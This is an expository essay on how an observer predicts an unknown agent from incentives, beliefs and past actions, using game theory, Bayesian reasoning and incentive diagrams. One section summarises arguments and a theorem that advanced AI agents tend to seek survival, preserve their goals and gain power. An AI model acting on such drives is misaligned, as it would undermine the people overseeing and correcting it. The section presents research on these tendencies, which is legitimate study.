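# Inferring the behaviour of an unknown agent from side effects, past interactions and incentives

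## What an observer knows and does not know about an unknown agent

An observer must predict what an unknown agent will do, and choose a response, without knowing what the agent wants, believes or can do. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A lender has this problem with a new borrower, and a government has it when a neighbour moves troops towards the border. Game theorists, economists, cognitive scientists, international relations scholars and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, and they disagree about what evidence the observer should use.

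### The dealing game

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do at every point where it may have to choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, such as money, winning, or a feeling of guilt.

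A small game shows how these pieces fit together. An observer can choose whether to deal with a partner it does not know. The observer gains 2 if the partner honours the deal, loses 4 if the partner cheats, and gets 0 if it stays out. The partner gets 3 by honouring the deal and 5 by cheating. Once the observer refuses to deal again, the partner gets 1 in each later period.

| | Partner honours | Partner cheats |
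|---|---|---|
| Observer deals | observer 2, partner 3 | observer −4, partner 5 |
| Observer stays out | observer 0, partner 1 | observer 0, partner 1 |

If the partner honours the deal with probability p, dealing is worth 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4, on average. This is more than 0 only if p is above 2/3. At p = 1/2, the observer loses 1 on average. The threshold depends only on the observer's own payoffs. If the observer lost 1 instead of 4 when cheated, the threshold would be 1/3. The observer does not need to know p exactly, because dealing is the better choice whether p is 0.7 or 0.99.

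A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about the other side. For the observer, dealing is the best response if it believes the probability that the partner will honour the deal is above 2/3. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. If the two parties meet only once, the partner gets 5 by cheating and 3 by honouring the deal. The observer can predict that the partner would cheat, so it stays out. The observer then gets 0 and the partner gets 1, whereas an honoured deal would have given them 2 and 3. If they can meet again, the partner must weigh the extra 2 it gains by cheating today against the income it gives up later, and honouring the deal may be the better choice.

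Equilibrium reasoning does not always give a single prediction. In the stag hunt, another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters who both hunt the deer get 2 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the deer alone gets 0. Both hunting the deer and both hunting hares are equilibria. Each hunter should choose the deer if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1/2, but the payoffs alone do not determine whether it should think that.

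### Harsanyi's types

So far the observer has known the partner's payoffs. Without that knowledge, the reasoning seems never to end. Player 1's choice depends on what it expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what it thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what it thinks player 2 thinks player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

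Harsanyi modelled players' ignorance about each other as a lottery. Before play starts, the lottery assigns each player a type, which covers everything private about that player: its payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi's example is two firms competing on price, where neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows about its own. In his model, each firm faces a rival drawn at random from a population of possible rivals with known proportions.

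Every player now knows the rules and is uncertain only about the outcomes of some of the draws, a situation game theorists could already analyse. A strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to each type the player might be. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of such rules in which every type's action is a best response, given what that type believes about the other players.

Later writers use "type" more loosely, for any hypothesis that fixes what an agent wants, knows or does in every situation. "Always honours" is a type in this sense, even though it doesn't explain the agent's motives. The observer in the dealing game can then compute p by multiplying the probability of each type by the probability that a partner of that type honours, and adding the results. Suppose 60 per cent of partners are steady and always honour, and the other 40 per cent are opportunists who honour one time in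 four. Then p = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the observer should deal, but only by a narrow margin.

This approach requires the players' separate beliefs to fit together as if everyone had started from the same odds and then learned their own type. Harsanyi called such games consistent, and in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) he showed that the shared distribution, which exists only in consistent games, is essentially unique. An observer that meets a stranger rarely has data on how common each type of partner is, so in practice it estimates the starting odds itself, and the partner may hold quite different ones.

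### Learning which type it is

Bayes' rule turns starting odds into better ones. The probability of a type after the evidence (the posterior) equals its probability before (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if that type is the true one (the likelihood), divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

P(type | evidence) = P(evidence | type) × P(type) / P(evidence)

With two types, odds are easier to work with. *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, states that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the observer thinks a partner is equally likely to be steady or an opportunist, and this time opportunists always cheat. At p = 1/2, the observer should stay out. It then finds that the partner has already bought the materials for the job. If three in five steady partners would have done so by now, and one in five opportunists,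 the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that the partner is steady move from 1:1 to 3:1, so p rises to 3/4 and dealing is now worth 0.5.

The discovery changed the odds because the two likelihoods differed. If opportunists had bought materials just as often, it would not have changed the odds, however encouraging it looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the same point about evidence in general, that it supports a hypothesis by undermining the competitors. The rule also has a limitation, which is that a type that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the observer sees.

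### Agents that make mistakes

To get a likelihood, the observer needs a model of how each type acts. Assuming that every type always takes its best action can rule out the correct type after one observation, because real agents make mistakes, get distracted, or have reasons the observer left out. For example, if the observer assumes that opportunists always cheat, one kept deal has likelihood zero for that type, and the observer rules it out permanently.

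The usual repair is the softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones still occur. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(η × value of a):

P(a) = exp(η V(a)) / [sum of exp(η V(b)) over all available actions b]

The parameter η ≥ 0 measures how closely the agent's choices follow value. At η = 0 the agent picks at random, and in the limit of large η it always takes the best action. In a single deal where honouring is worth 3 to the partner and cheating is worth 5, the partner honours with probability 1/(1 + exp(2η)). That is 50 per cent at η = 0, 27 per cent at 0.5, 12 per cent at 1 and 2 per cent at 2. Because the probability never exceeds one half, no amount of randomness in the partner's choices would justify a one-off deal on these payoffs.

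Helzner (2026) recounts in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that three separate lines of work led to this formula: the psychologist Duncan Luce's axioms for choice (1959), the economist Daniel McFadden's model of people whose utilities contain a random part (1974), and the Boltzmann distribution in physics. Luce's key assumption, in the version given in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), is that the odds of choosing a over b do not depend on which other options are available.

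That assumption can go wrong. If the partner has two ways of cheating, each worth 5 and with no important difference between them, its probability of honouring at η = 1 drops from 12 to 6 per cent merely because the observer listed one option twice.

The size of η is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten changes choices exactly as multiplying η by ten would. Helzner therefore fixes the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1, and even then he compares values of η only within one experimental design. An observer that uses an η estimated in another setting with different stakes has no reason to trust the resulting predictions.

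When both sides choose noisily, each has to allow for the other's noise. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which everyone's choices are noisy responses to expected payoffs and everyone's beliefs match the resulting choices. With the softmax form of noise, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors shrink to zero, though only some Nash equilibria can be reached this way. The model fits many laboratory data sets, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without further assumptions about the errors, the general model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game where the players move once and simultaneously. To make a prediction that could fail, the observer has to commit to a form of noise before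 seeing the data.

### What may be unknown

Harsanyi listed three things a player may not know: what physical outcome each combination of strategies produces, how the players value those outcomes, and which strategies are available to them. He then treated all three as ignorance about payoffs. If an army lacks the guns for an attack, the analyst can treat the attack as available but give it a payoff so low that the army would never launch it. This makes a game easier to solve, but it is useful to keep the three kinds of ignorance separate when an observer must decide what to do next.

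Suppose the observer deals and the goods never arrive. Perhaps the partner prefers 5 to 3 and cares little about later business, which is a fact about its goals. Perhaps it would have honoured the deal if it had believed that the observer would refuse to deal again. A credible warning could fix that, but it would not help if the partner tried to deliver and lacked the ability. Or perhaps the partner doesn't weigh its options and follows a fixed routine, such as shipping only to customers who complain. The unknown is then its strategy, and the observer can do well by learning the routine, without any theory of motives.

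An observer may also be uncertain about the agent's strategy. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how computer programs model one another and people, ask whether each method allows the modelled agent to randomise, allows its behaviour to change as it learns, and assumes that the parts of the past it reacts to are known. They warn that predictions can be very unreliable if this last information is missing and the method cannot reconstruct it. In many settings, the observer does not see the agent's action and has to infer it from changes in the surroundings.

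An outcome may also have no agent behind it, for example if the ship sank in a storm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates decision theory, which treats outcomes as "moves of nature", from game theory, where outcomes come from the interaction of deliberating agents. The difference matters in practice because a storm does not respond to the threat of lost business. An observer that mistakes bad weather for cheating cuts off a good partner, while one that makes the opposite mistake will lose another 4.

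Predicting an action is different from explaining it. Suppose two partners can each gain 2 by cheating. One thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the observer will cut it off for cheating, which would cost it 6 in future income. The other puts the chance at 1/4 and the cost at 12. Both expect cheating to lose them 3 in future income, which is more than the gain, so both honour their deals. The observer cannot tell them apart, however many deals they make on these terms. If both then learn that the observer cuts off only one cheat in five, their expected losses become 1.2 and 2.4. The first partner's loss is now less than the gain, so it starts to cheat, while the second still honours its deals.

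Helzner found the same problem in a formal model of choice under uncertainty. Beliefs and wants affect choices only in combination, and realistic amounts of data determined η well but left beliefs and wants hard to separate. Adding choices between lotteries with stated odds makes the wants recoverable in principle, but in his simulations it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1 per cent. This uncertainty is acceptable if an observer only needs to know whether p is above 2/3 under conditions that will stay as they are, but not if it plans to change those conditions.

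### Four views of what to do

Game theorists following John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and John Nash use incentives to predict behaviour. They work out which actions the game rewards and expect the agent to take them. Others rely on the record of past actions. In George Brown's "fictitious play" (1951), each player expects the other to keep choosing actions with the same frequencies as before, and in Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's "rational learning" (1993), players apply Bayes' rule to each other's possible strategies. Researchers on plan and activity recognition, along with economists and international relations scholars who study signalling, infer an agent's goals from what it leaves behind or chooses to show. Classical chess programs followed von Neumann's minimax rule and chose moves that hold up against the strongest possible opponent, so it mattered little who the opponent was.

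## Predicting an agent from the incentives of the game

An observer can often work out an agent's incentives before the agent has done anything. A new trading partner has no record and has left no traces, and anything it says about itself may be false. But the observer can read the contract, look up the price of the goods and find out how the law punishes cheating. Incentives also help the observer reason about how an agent might respond to terms that nobody has tried yet. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues similarly argue that incentives help us predict what an artificial agent will do even when we don't fully understand its internal workings.

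To use this method, the observer must know how the agent values each outcome. Inferring those values from the agent's behaviour is a separate problem, so the observer usually starts from general knowledge, such as that most firms want money. Game theorists can then make more precise predictions only by making stronger assumptions about what the agent believes.

### Actions that no belief can justify

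One action strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the other players do. An agent that knows its own payoffs and wants the highest one will never choose the dominated action, so the observer can rule it out without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs.

A random mixture of actions can dominate an action that no single action dominates. Suppose a supplier must choose its stock before it knows which of two products a customer will order. The supplier earns 3 if it stocks only the product ordered, 0 if it stocks only the other, and 1 if it stocks some of each. Neither single product beats stocking both in every case, but tossing a coin between them earns 1.5 on average whatever the customer orders. If the supplier gives probability q to an order for the first product, it expects to earn 3q from stocking only the first and 3(1 − q) from stocking only the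 second. One of these is always at least 1.5, so no belief could justify stocking both.

In the dealing game, cheating does not strictly dominate honouring, so this test alone does not predict that the partner will cheat. If the observer deals, the partner gets 5 by cheating and 3 by honouring, but if the observer stays out, the partner gets 1 whichever it planned to do. The prediction that the partner cheats in a single meeting depends on the partner deciding after the observer has dealt, when only the payoffs of 5 and 3 are still possible. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) found that information about who moves when and what they know often lets an analyst exclude equilibria that seem unreasonable.

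The observer can rule out more if it assumes that the players also expect each other to be rational. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and a rational player has no reason to guess higher. Players who also believe that the others are rational have no reason to guess above 44.4, because they expect an average of at most 66.7. If they also believe that the others share this belief, the limit falls to 29.6, and further rounds of reasoning push it towards 0.

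The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) presents the general result as the field's fundamental theorem. If players are rational, and all of them believe this, believe that the others believe it, and so on without end, they choose only actions that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Predicting play in the guessing game also requires assuming that players avoid actions that can tie with a better one but never beat it, because guesses of 80 and 66.7 sometimes both lose.

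### Rationalizability and equilibrium

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, reached nearly the same set of actions in a different way, as Pearce did independently. Bernheim assumed that players assign probabilities to their opponents' choices and choose the best action given those probabilities, and that all of this is common knowledge. An action is rationalizable if the player can justify it by a belief about what its opponent will do, the opponent could justify doing that by a belief about what the player will do, and so on forever. With two players, the rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. With more than two, Bernheim's set can be smaller, because he did not let a player believe that its opponents' choices are correlated.

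His example has two players with four actions each. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| a3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| a4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

B will never play b4, because tossing a coin between b1 and b3 pays B more on average whatever A does. A can then drop a4, whose only appeal was the payoff of 10 against b4. No other action can be ruled out. Four of them support each other in a loop, since A plays a1 if it expects b3, B plays b3 if it expects a3, A plays a3 if it expects b1, and B plays b1 if it expects a1. The only equilibrium is a2 and b2, which pays each player 3. Bernheim points out that if both players stick to their first and third actions and are equally good at outguessing each other, they can expect 3.5 each,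 so both would prefer to rule out their equilibrium actions.

Equilibrium therefore also requires the players' expectations to be correct, which rationality alone does not guarantee. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that if two players each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects them to do, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. The probabilities in such an equilibrium can describe one player's uncertainty about what the other will do, so neither player has to choose at random.

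An observer that meets a stranger may know the payoffs and be willing to assume that the stranger is rational, but it rarely knows what the stranger expects it to do. Bernheim asks the reader to imagine playing against him. The reader might deviate from equilibrium, suspecting that Bernheim will do something unconventional, or Bernheim might play the conventional action because he thinks the reader will. He considers this a question of psychology, not of rationality. In some games, equilibrium actions are the only rationalizable ones. In the broad class he studied, this generally requires a single equilibrium that players would also reach from any starting point by repeatedly responding to each other's last move, and he calls these requirements extremely demanding.

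### When honouring pays

Suppose the observer and the partner can meet in every period, but the observer will never deal with the partner again once the partner has cheated. The partner's discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to it now. d is low if the partner is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

A partner that always honours gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Honouring is at least as good if

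3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so the partner honours if d is at least 1/2. At d = 0.4, honouring is worth 5 and cheating 5.67. At d = 0.8, honouring is worth 15 and cheating 9.

The threshold is the gain from cheating once divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the income after the relationship ends, which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If the partner could earn 2 instead of 1 elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 2/3. An observer that cannot measure d can still predict that a better alternative will make this partner less reliable.

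The calculation only works if the partner believes the observer will carry out its threat. The partner has reason to believe this, because an observer that expects more cheating gets 0 by staying out and −4 by dealing. The relationship must also have no known end. If both sides know that the tenth deal is the last, the partner will cheat in it, so the observer will refuse it. The partner then has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal.

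Future business also affects the observer's own decision. If the observer's discount factor is 1/2, it gains a total of 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 from a patient partner and loses 4 once to an impatient one. It should therefore make the first deal if it thinks the probability that the partner is patient is above 1/2, compared with 2/3 in a single meeting.

### Many equilibria

A discount factor above 1/2 makes honouring possible but not certain. If the observer never deals and the partner would cheat in any deal, neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

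There are other equilibria in between. In one, the partner honours three deals in a row and cheats on every fourth, and the observer tolerates this but ends the relationship after any further cheating. The observer averages (2 + 2 + 2 − 4)/4 = 0.5 per deal, which is better than nothing, and the partner averages 3.5. This is an equilibrium only if both are patient enough. If the observer's discount factor were below about 0.81, it would drop out just before the bad deal.

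Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the dealing game, that lowest payoff is 0 for the observer and 1 for the partner. More patience therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also makes behaviour harder to predict from the payoffs.

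*Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* describes two opposing criticisms of Nash equilibrium. Bernheim and Pearce thought it rules out some rational behaviour. Reinhard Selten and others thought it allows too much, so they proposed refinements, which are further tests that an equilibrium must pass. One test is whether players would carry out their threats when the time came. Another is whether the equilibrium survives a small chance of mistakes.

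Bernheim illustrates the second kind of test with a game in which two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1, the higher loses 1, and a tie pays nothing. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice, yet every integer is rationalizable, because a player can justify 50 by expecting 51, which its opponent can justify by expecting 52, and so on. If every number has at least a tiny chance of coming up, only 1 can be justified.

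Forward induction, a further refinement, predicts a player's next move from the options it has given up. In the stag hunt, where a deer is worth 2 to each hunter and a hare 1, suppose a hunter turns down a sure wage of 1.5 to join the hunt. A hare is worth less than the wage, so the hunter cannot be planning to catch one, and the other hunter should expect it to go for the deer.

Refinements help less with repeated dealing. Never dealing and dealing until the partner cheats both pass the test of credible threats when d is at least 1/2. The observer needs another reason to expect one rather than the other, and Thomas Schelling's focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone, can provide it. In an example Bernheim takes from Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building,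 so each pair usually meets. If a native must meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place is obvious.

The native and the tourist have the same payoffs as the pairs that succeed, but they lack a shared background. An observer may not know an unknown agent's background, but it can sometimes create a focal point by talking to the agent first. Bernheim notes that if players agree on an equilibrium before they play, each has a reason to keep to it even though nothing binds them. In the dealing game, an agreement to honour every deal could work this way if d is at least 1/2. It would not work in a single meeting, because the partner would still gain by breaking it.

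### How people play the guessing game

An observer can mispredict players even when a game has only one equilibrium. In the guessing game, that equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. In the experiments Rosemarie Nagel reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), first guesses averaged around 36, so the best guess was about 24. In a 2005 competition in the Danish newspaper Politiken, the average among 19,196 participants was about 33. A player who guessed 0 because they expected equilibrium play would have lost both times. When the same group plays repeatedly, guesses fall towards 0, so equilibrium predicts the guesses of experienced players better than those of newcomers.

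Level-k models explain the first guesses by assuming that people stop reasoning early. A level-0 player picks at random, so its guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is level 0 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player thinks everyone else is level 1 and guesses 22. Many of the guesses in the Danish competition were at or near 33, and a smaller group was near 22.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, and an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many games. At that average, level-0 and level-1 players occur in the ratio 2 to 3. A level-2 player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. Over the whole population, the model gives an average guess of about 33.5,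 close to what people guessed in both cases.

The observer has to decide what a level-0 player does before these models can predict anything, and the predictions depend heavily on that choice. Random guessing is a natural assumption in the guessing game, but it is less obvious what a thoughtless partner would do in the dealing game. A level-1 observer stays out if the partner honours half the time, but deals if the partner honours out of habit.

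Quantal response models, in which players choose noisily and allow for each other's noise, correct the prediction differently, by replacing the sharp threshold at d = 1/2 with a gradual rise in the probability of honouring. A partner that chooses once between honouring forever and cheating now, by the softmax rule with η = 1, honours with a probability of 34 per cent at d = 0.4, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 0.6. The probability passes 2/3, the level that makes a single deal worthwhile for the observer, at about d = 0.57. A full quantal response equilibrium would also allow for later mistakes by both sides.

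An observer that uses either kind of model still starts from the payoffs, but it also needs an estimate of how far the agent thinks ahead or how noisily it chooses. If the agent is a stranger, the observer can only base that estimate on how other people have played, and experiments are needed to find out whether such estimates carry over from one game to another.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

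In a larger game, it can be hard to see who has a reason to do what. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams (2001) represent the game as a network in which circles are chance events, rectangles are decisions and diamonds are payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and the other arrows show what affects what.

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked what such a diagram must contain for an agent to care about its decision at all. They found four patterns:

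- **Direct effect.** The agent changes its own payoff without going through anyone else's decision, as when a partner keeps the money.
- **Manipulation.** The agent changes what another agent stands to gain, and so gets it to act in a useful way. A partner that offers a discount to win an order is doing this.
- **Signalling.** The agent knows something that matters to another agent and acts so as to communicate it.
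- **Revealing or denying.** The agent controls whether another agent gets some information, for example by letting an inspector in or keeping the inspector out.

If none of the four is present, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, provided all the agents ignore information that makes no difference to them. If one is present, the agent would have such a reason under some payoffs and probabilities, but the diagram doesn't show whether the actual ones are among them.

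In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2012) turned this into an algorithm and tried it on a card game. Player A sees a high, medium or low card and tells B what it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $2 for low, whatever the card is. Because the card does not affect A's payoff, A has no reason to base its claim on the card, and B should ignore the claim. A third player, C, also sees the card and wins $10 for predicting B's guess. B sees C's choice before guessing, but should ignore it too, because the card does not affect C's payoff either. The algorithm reduces a game tree with 27 endpoints to two trees with 9 each. It also gives B a reason to disregard A's claim without having to judge A's honesty.

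Their other example is closer to the observer's problem. A principal hires an agent for two tasks in sequence and offers a price for each. The principal cannot see whether the agent is good or bad. The agent chooses high or low effort. Bad agents prefer low effort, though a higher price makes high effort more attractive to both types. The result of the first task changes the agent's reputation, which the principal considers before making the second offer.

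The algorithm found all four patterns in this game. Everyone's decisions affect their own payoffs directly, and the principal manipulates the agent through the price. In the first task, the agent may work hard for either of two reasons, which the principal would like to tell apart. A good agent works hard to show that it is good, which is signalling. A bad agent may work hard to pass as good and get a better price for the second task, which Antos and Pfeffer classify as manipulation. The principal should therefore expect, before seeing any work, that either type may work hard.

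The fourth pattern is about how the principal can respond. If the first price is very high, both types work hard and the principal learns little. A moderate price puts the first task at some risk, but it may separate the types. If 95 per cent of both types work hard at a high price, good work leaves the principal's odds unchanged. If 90 per cent of good agents and 30 per cent of bad ones work hard at a moderate price, good work turns even odds into 3 to 1 in favour of a good agent.

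The algorithm does not measure how strong any of these motives is, and Antos and Pfeffer supplied the story behind each pattern themselves. They also doubt that people always ignore information that is irrelevant to their payoffs. If C in the card game likes telling the truth, B would be wrong to ignore C.

Other researchers have used similar diagrams to ask which variables an agent will respond to or try to control. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines two types of incentive for a single agent. The agent has a response incentive on a variable if a change in the variable would change the agent's optimal decision. It has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its payoff through that variable.

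An analyst can test for both incentives using a graph. The test for an instrumental control incentive is to look for a chain of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's payoff. In repeated dealing, the partner's delivery affects the observer's opinion of it, which affects future orders, which affect the partner's income, so the partner has an instrumental control incentive on the observer's opinion. To test for a response incentive, the analyst first deletes every arrow that brings the agent information it has no use for, then looks for a chain from the variable to the decision. If the partner sees the market price before it delivers, and a high price makes it more profitable to sell the goods to someone else, the observer should expect deliveries to depend on the price.

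The tests are sound and complete. If a diagram fails the test, no payoffs or probabilities that fit the diagram could create the incentive, and if it passes, some of them would. The observer can therefore use the tests when it knows what affects what but doesn't know the payoffs or probabilities.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) adds impact incentives, which cover the variables that an agent will affect whether it means to or not. For example, a partner's lorries wear down the road to the observer's warehouse. The partner gains nothing from the damage, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the road, but the observer can still predict the wear.

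With several agents, a change in one part of the game can lead everyone to choose new strategies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagrams to cover this. It adds a node for the rule behind each decision and for the probabilities behind each chance event, with arrows that show which rules depend on which. An analyst can then ask, for example, whether a change would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. If an observer starts to inspect deliveries without the partner knowing, the partner goes on as before and the inspections catch any cheating. If the partner knows, it may stop cheating, and the observer may then find the inspections no longer worth their cost. The diagram distinguishes these cases, but the analyst still has to assume how the agents make decisions, and in a game with several equilibria the answer may differ between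 them.

### When the agent's goals are unknown

All of these methods assume that the observer knows roughly what the agent wants. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an observer can predict some behaviour without knowing this. They were writing about advanced artificial agents, but their reasoning applies to other agents too. Whatever an agent wants, it is usually more likely to get it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals and has more resources. A government that doesn't know why a neighbour is invading can still expect the invading army to protect its supply lines.

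Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small case shows how the theorem works. An agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a second fork with three outcomes. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome is on the right. An observer that considers all 24 equally likely should expect the agent to turn right with probability 3/4.

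Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent could achieve from a given position across many possible goals. If the four values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the left path is worth 1/2 on average. The right path is worth 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values. Their theorem covers larger environments in which the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other. For any assignment of values to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those values favour the side with more options as favour the other.

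An observer can rely on the theorem only if the agent chooses optimally and can fully observe its environment, and the environment has finitely many states and the right symmetry. The theorem also counts rearrangements of goals, and real agents may not have goals in those proportions. For example, if four in five of the agents that reach the fork most want the outcome on the left, most of them will turn left.

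In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow examined the wider claim by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which fits the fork example, and another towards keeping the same desires. He also found a bias towards leaving less to chance. This is because the value of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, and when an agent compares many options, an average is rarely the highest value. But he did not find a general bias towards surviving, acquiring resources or self-improving.

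Suppose an agent can take some resources or leave them, and each action leads to one definite outcome. If the agent's desires are random, it is as likely to prefer one outcome as the other. Most agents will want the resources only if they open up further choices, as the right path does. So the observer has to ask what the agent could do with the resources later. The invading army needs its supply lines for almost anything it might do next, so that prediction is well supported. The claim that any agent will try to acquire as much as possible has much less support.

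An action that suits nearly every goal is easy to predict, but the observer learns little from it about the agent's goals. Suppose steady partners honour 95 per cent of small deals, and opportunists honour 90 per cent to get a chance at larger ones. If the observer starts from even odds, ten honoured deals in a row would raise the probability that the partner is steady only to 63 per cent. The observer could be fairly confident that the partner would honour an eleventh small deal and still have little idea what the partner would do with a large one.

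## Predicting an agent from its past actions

If a partner has honoured ten small deals, an observer can predict that it will honour the eleventh without knowing why it honoured the others, as long as the observer assumes the partner will go on acting as it has so far. Predicting this from incentives would require knowing the partner's payoffs, its patience, what it believes, and which of many equilibria they are in. The partner's past actions already reflect all of these, along with its habits and mistakes. Similarly, in the game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, someone who has seen one crowd average 33 can guess 22 against a similar crowd, with no theory of how far people think ahead.

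The record of past actions is also useful when the agent doesn't weigh its options, as with the supplier that ships only to customers who complain. Albrecht and Stone note that many methods for predicting actions work the same way whether the agents' goals agree or conflict, because these methods use only the actions.

### Counting past actions

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the simplest method of predicting an agent's next action from its past ones. Each player starts with any action. Before each later round, it counts how often the other player has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the other player's next action, and chooses its best response.

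If the partner in the dealing game has honoured seven deals out of ten, the observer estimates the chance that it will honour the next at 0.7. This is above the threshold of 2/3, so the observer deals. If the partner has honoured only six, the observer doesn't deal. Unless the observer can watch the partner deal with others, it then gets no new evidence, and its estimate stays at 0.6 even if the partner has improved.

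Fictitious play treats the other player's actions as independent draws with fixed probabilities. The partner that honours three deals in a row and cheats on every fourth honours 75 per cent of its deals overall, so an observer that counts only totals always deals and averages 0.5 per period. An observer that separately counts what happens after three honoured deals would predict the cheating. If it sits out those periods and the partner's cycle continues anyway, it averages 1.5.

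Keeping a separate count for each sequence of past events requires more data. An observer that does this for the last ten deals needs 1,024 counts, and most will be empty. Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to choose what to count. One method tries every subset of the recent events and uses the one that gives the most certain prediction. Another looks for the shortest stretch of history that predicts almost as well as the longest. Some poker programs start by assuming equilibrium play and shift gradually towards the frequencies they observe, so they can make reasonable forecasts before the record is long enough to use.

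### Where fictitious play does not settle

When both players use fictitious play, the frequencies of their actions sometimes approach an equilibrium. Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proved that this happens in any two-player game with finitely many actions where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Berger notes that Brown's players updated their counts in turn, whereas players in the modern version update at the same time. Berger found a simple proof that Brown's version converges in a large class of games where each outcome can be assigned a number that rises whenever a player gains by changing its own action.

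In other games the frequencies never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964, a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which the players' interests are not directly opposed. The row player chooses a, b or c, and the column player chooses A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | row 0, column 0 | row 2, column 1 | row 1, column 2 |
| b | row 1, column 2 | row 0, column 0 | row 2, column 1 |
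| c | row 2, column 1 | row 1, column 2 | row 0, column 0 |

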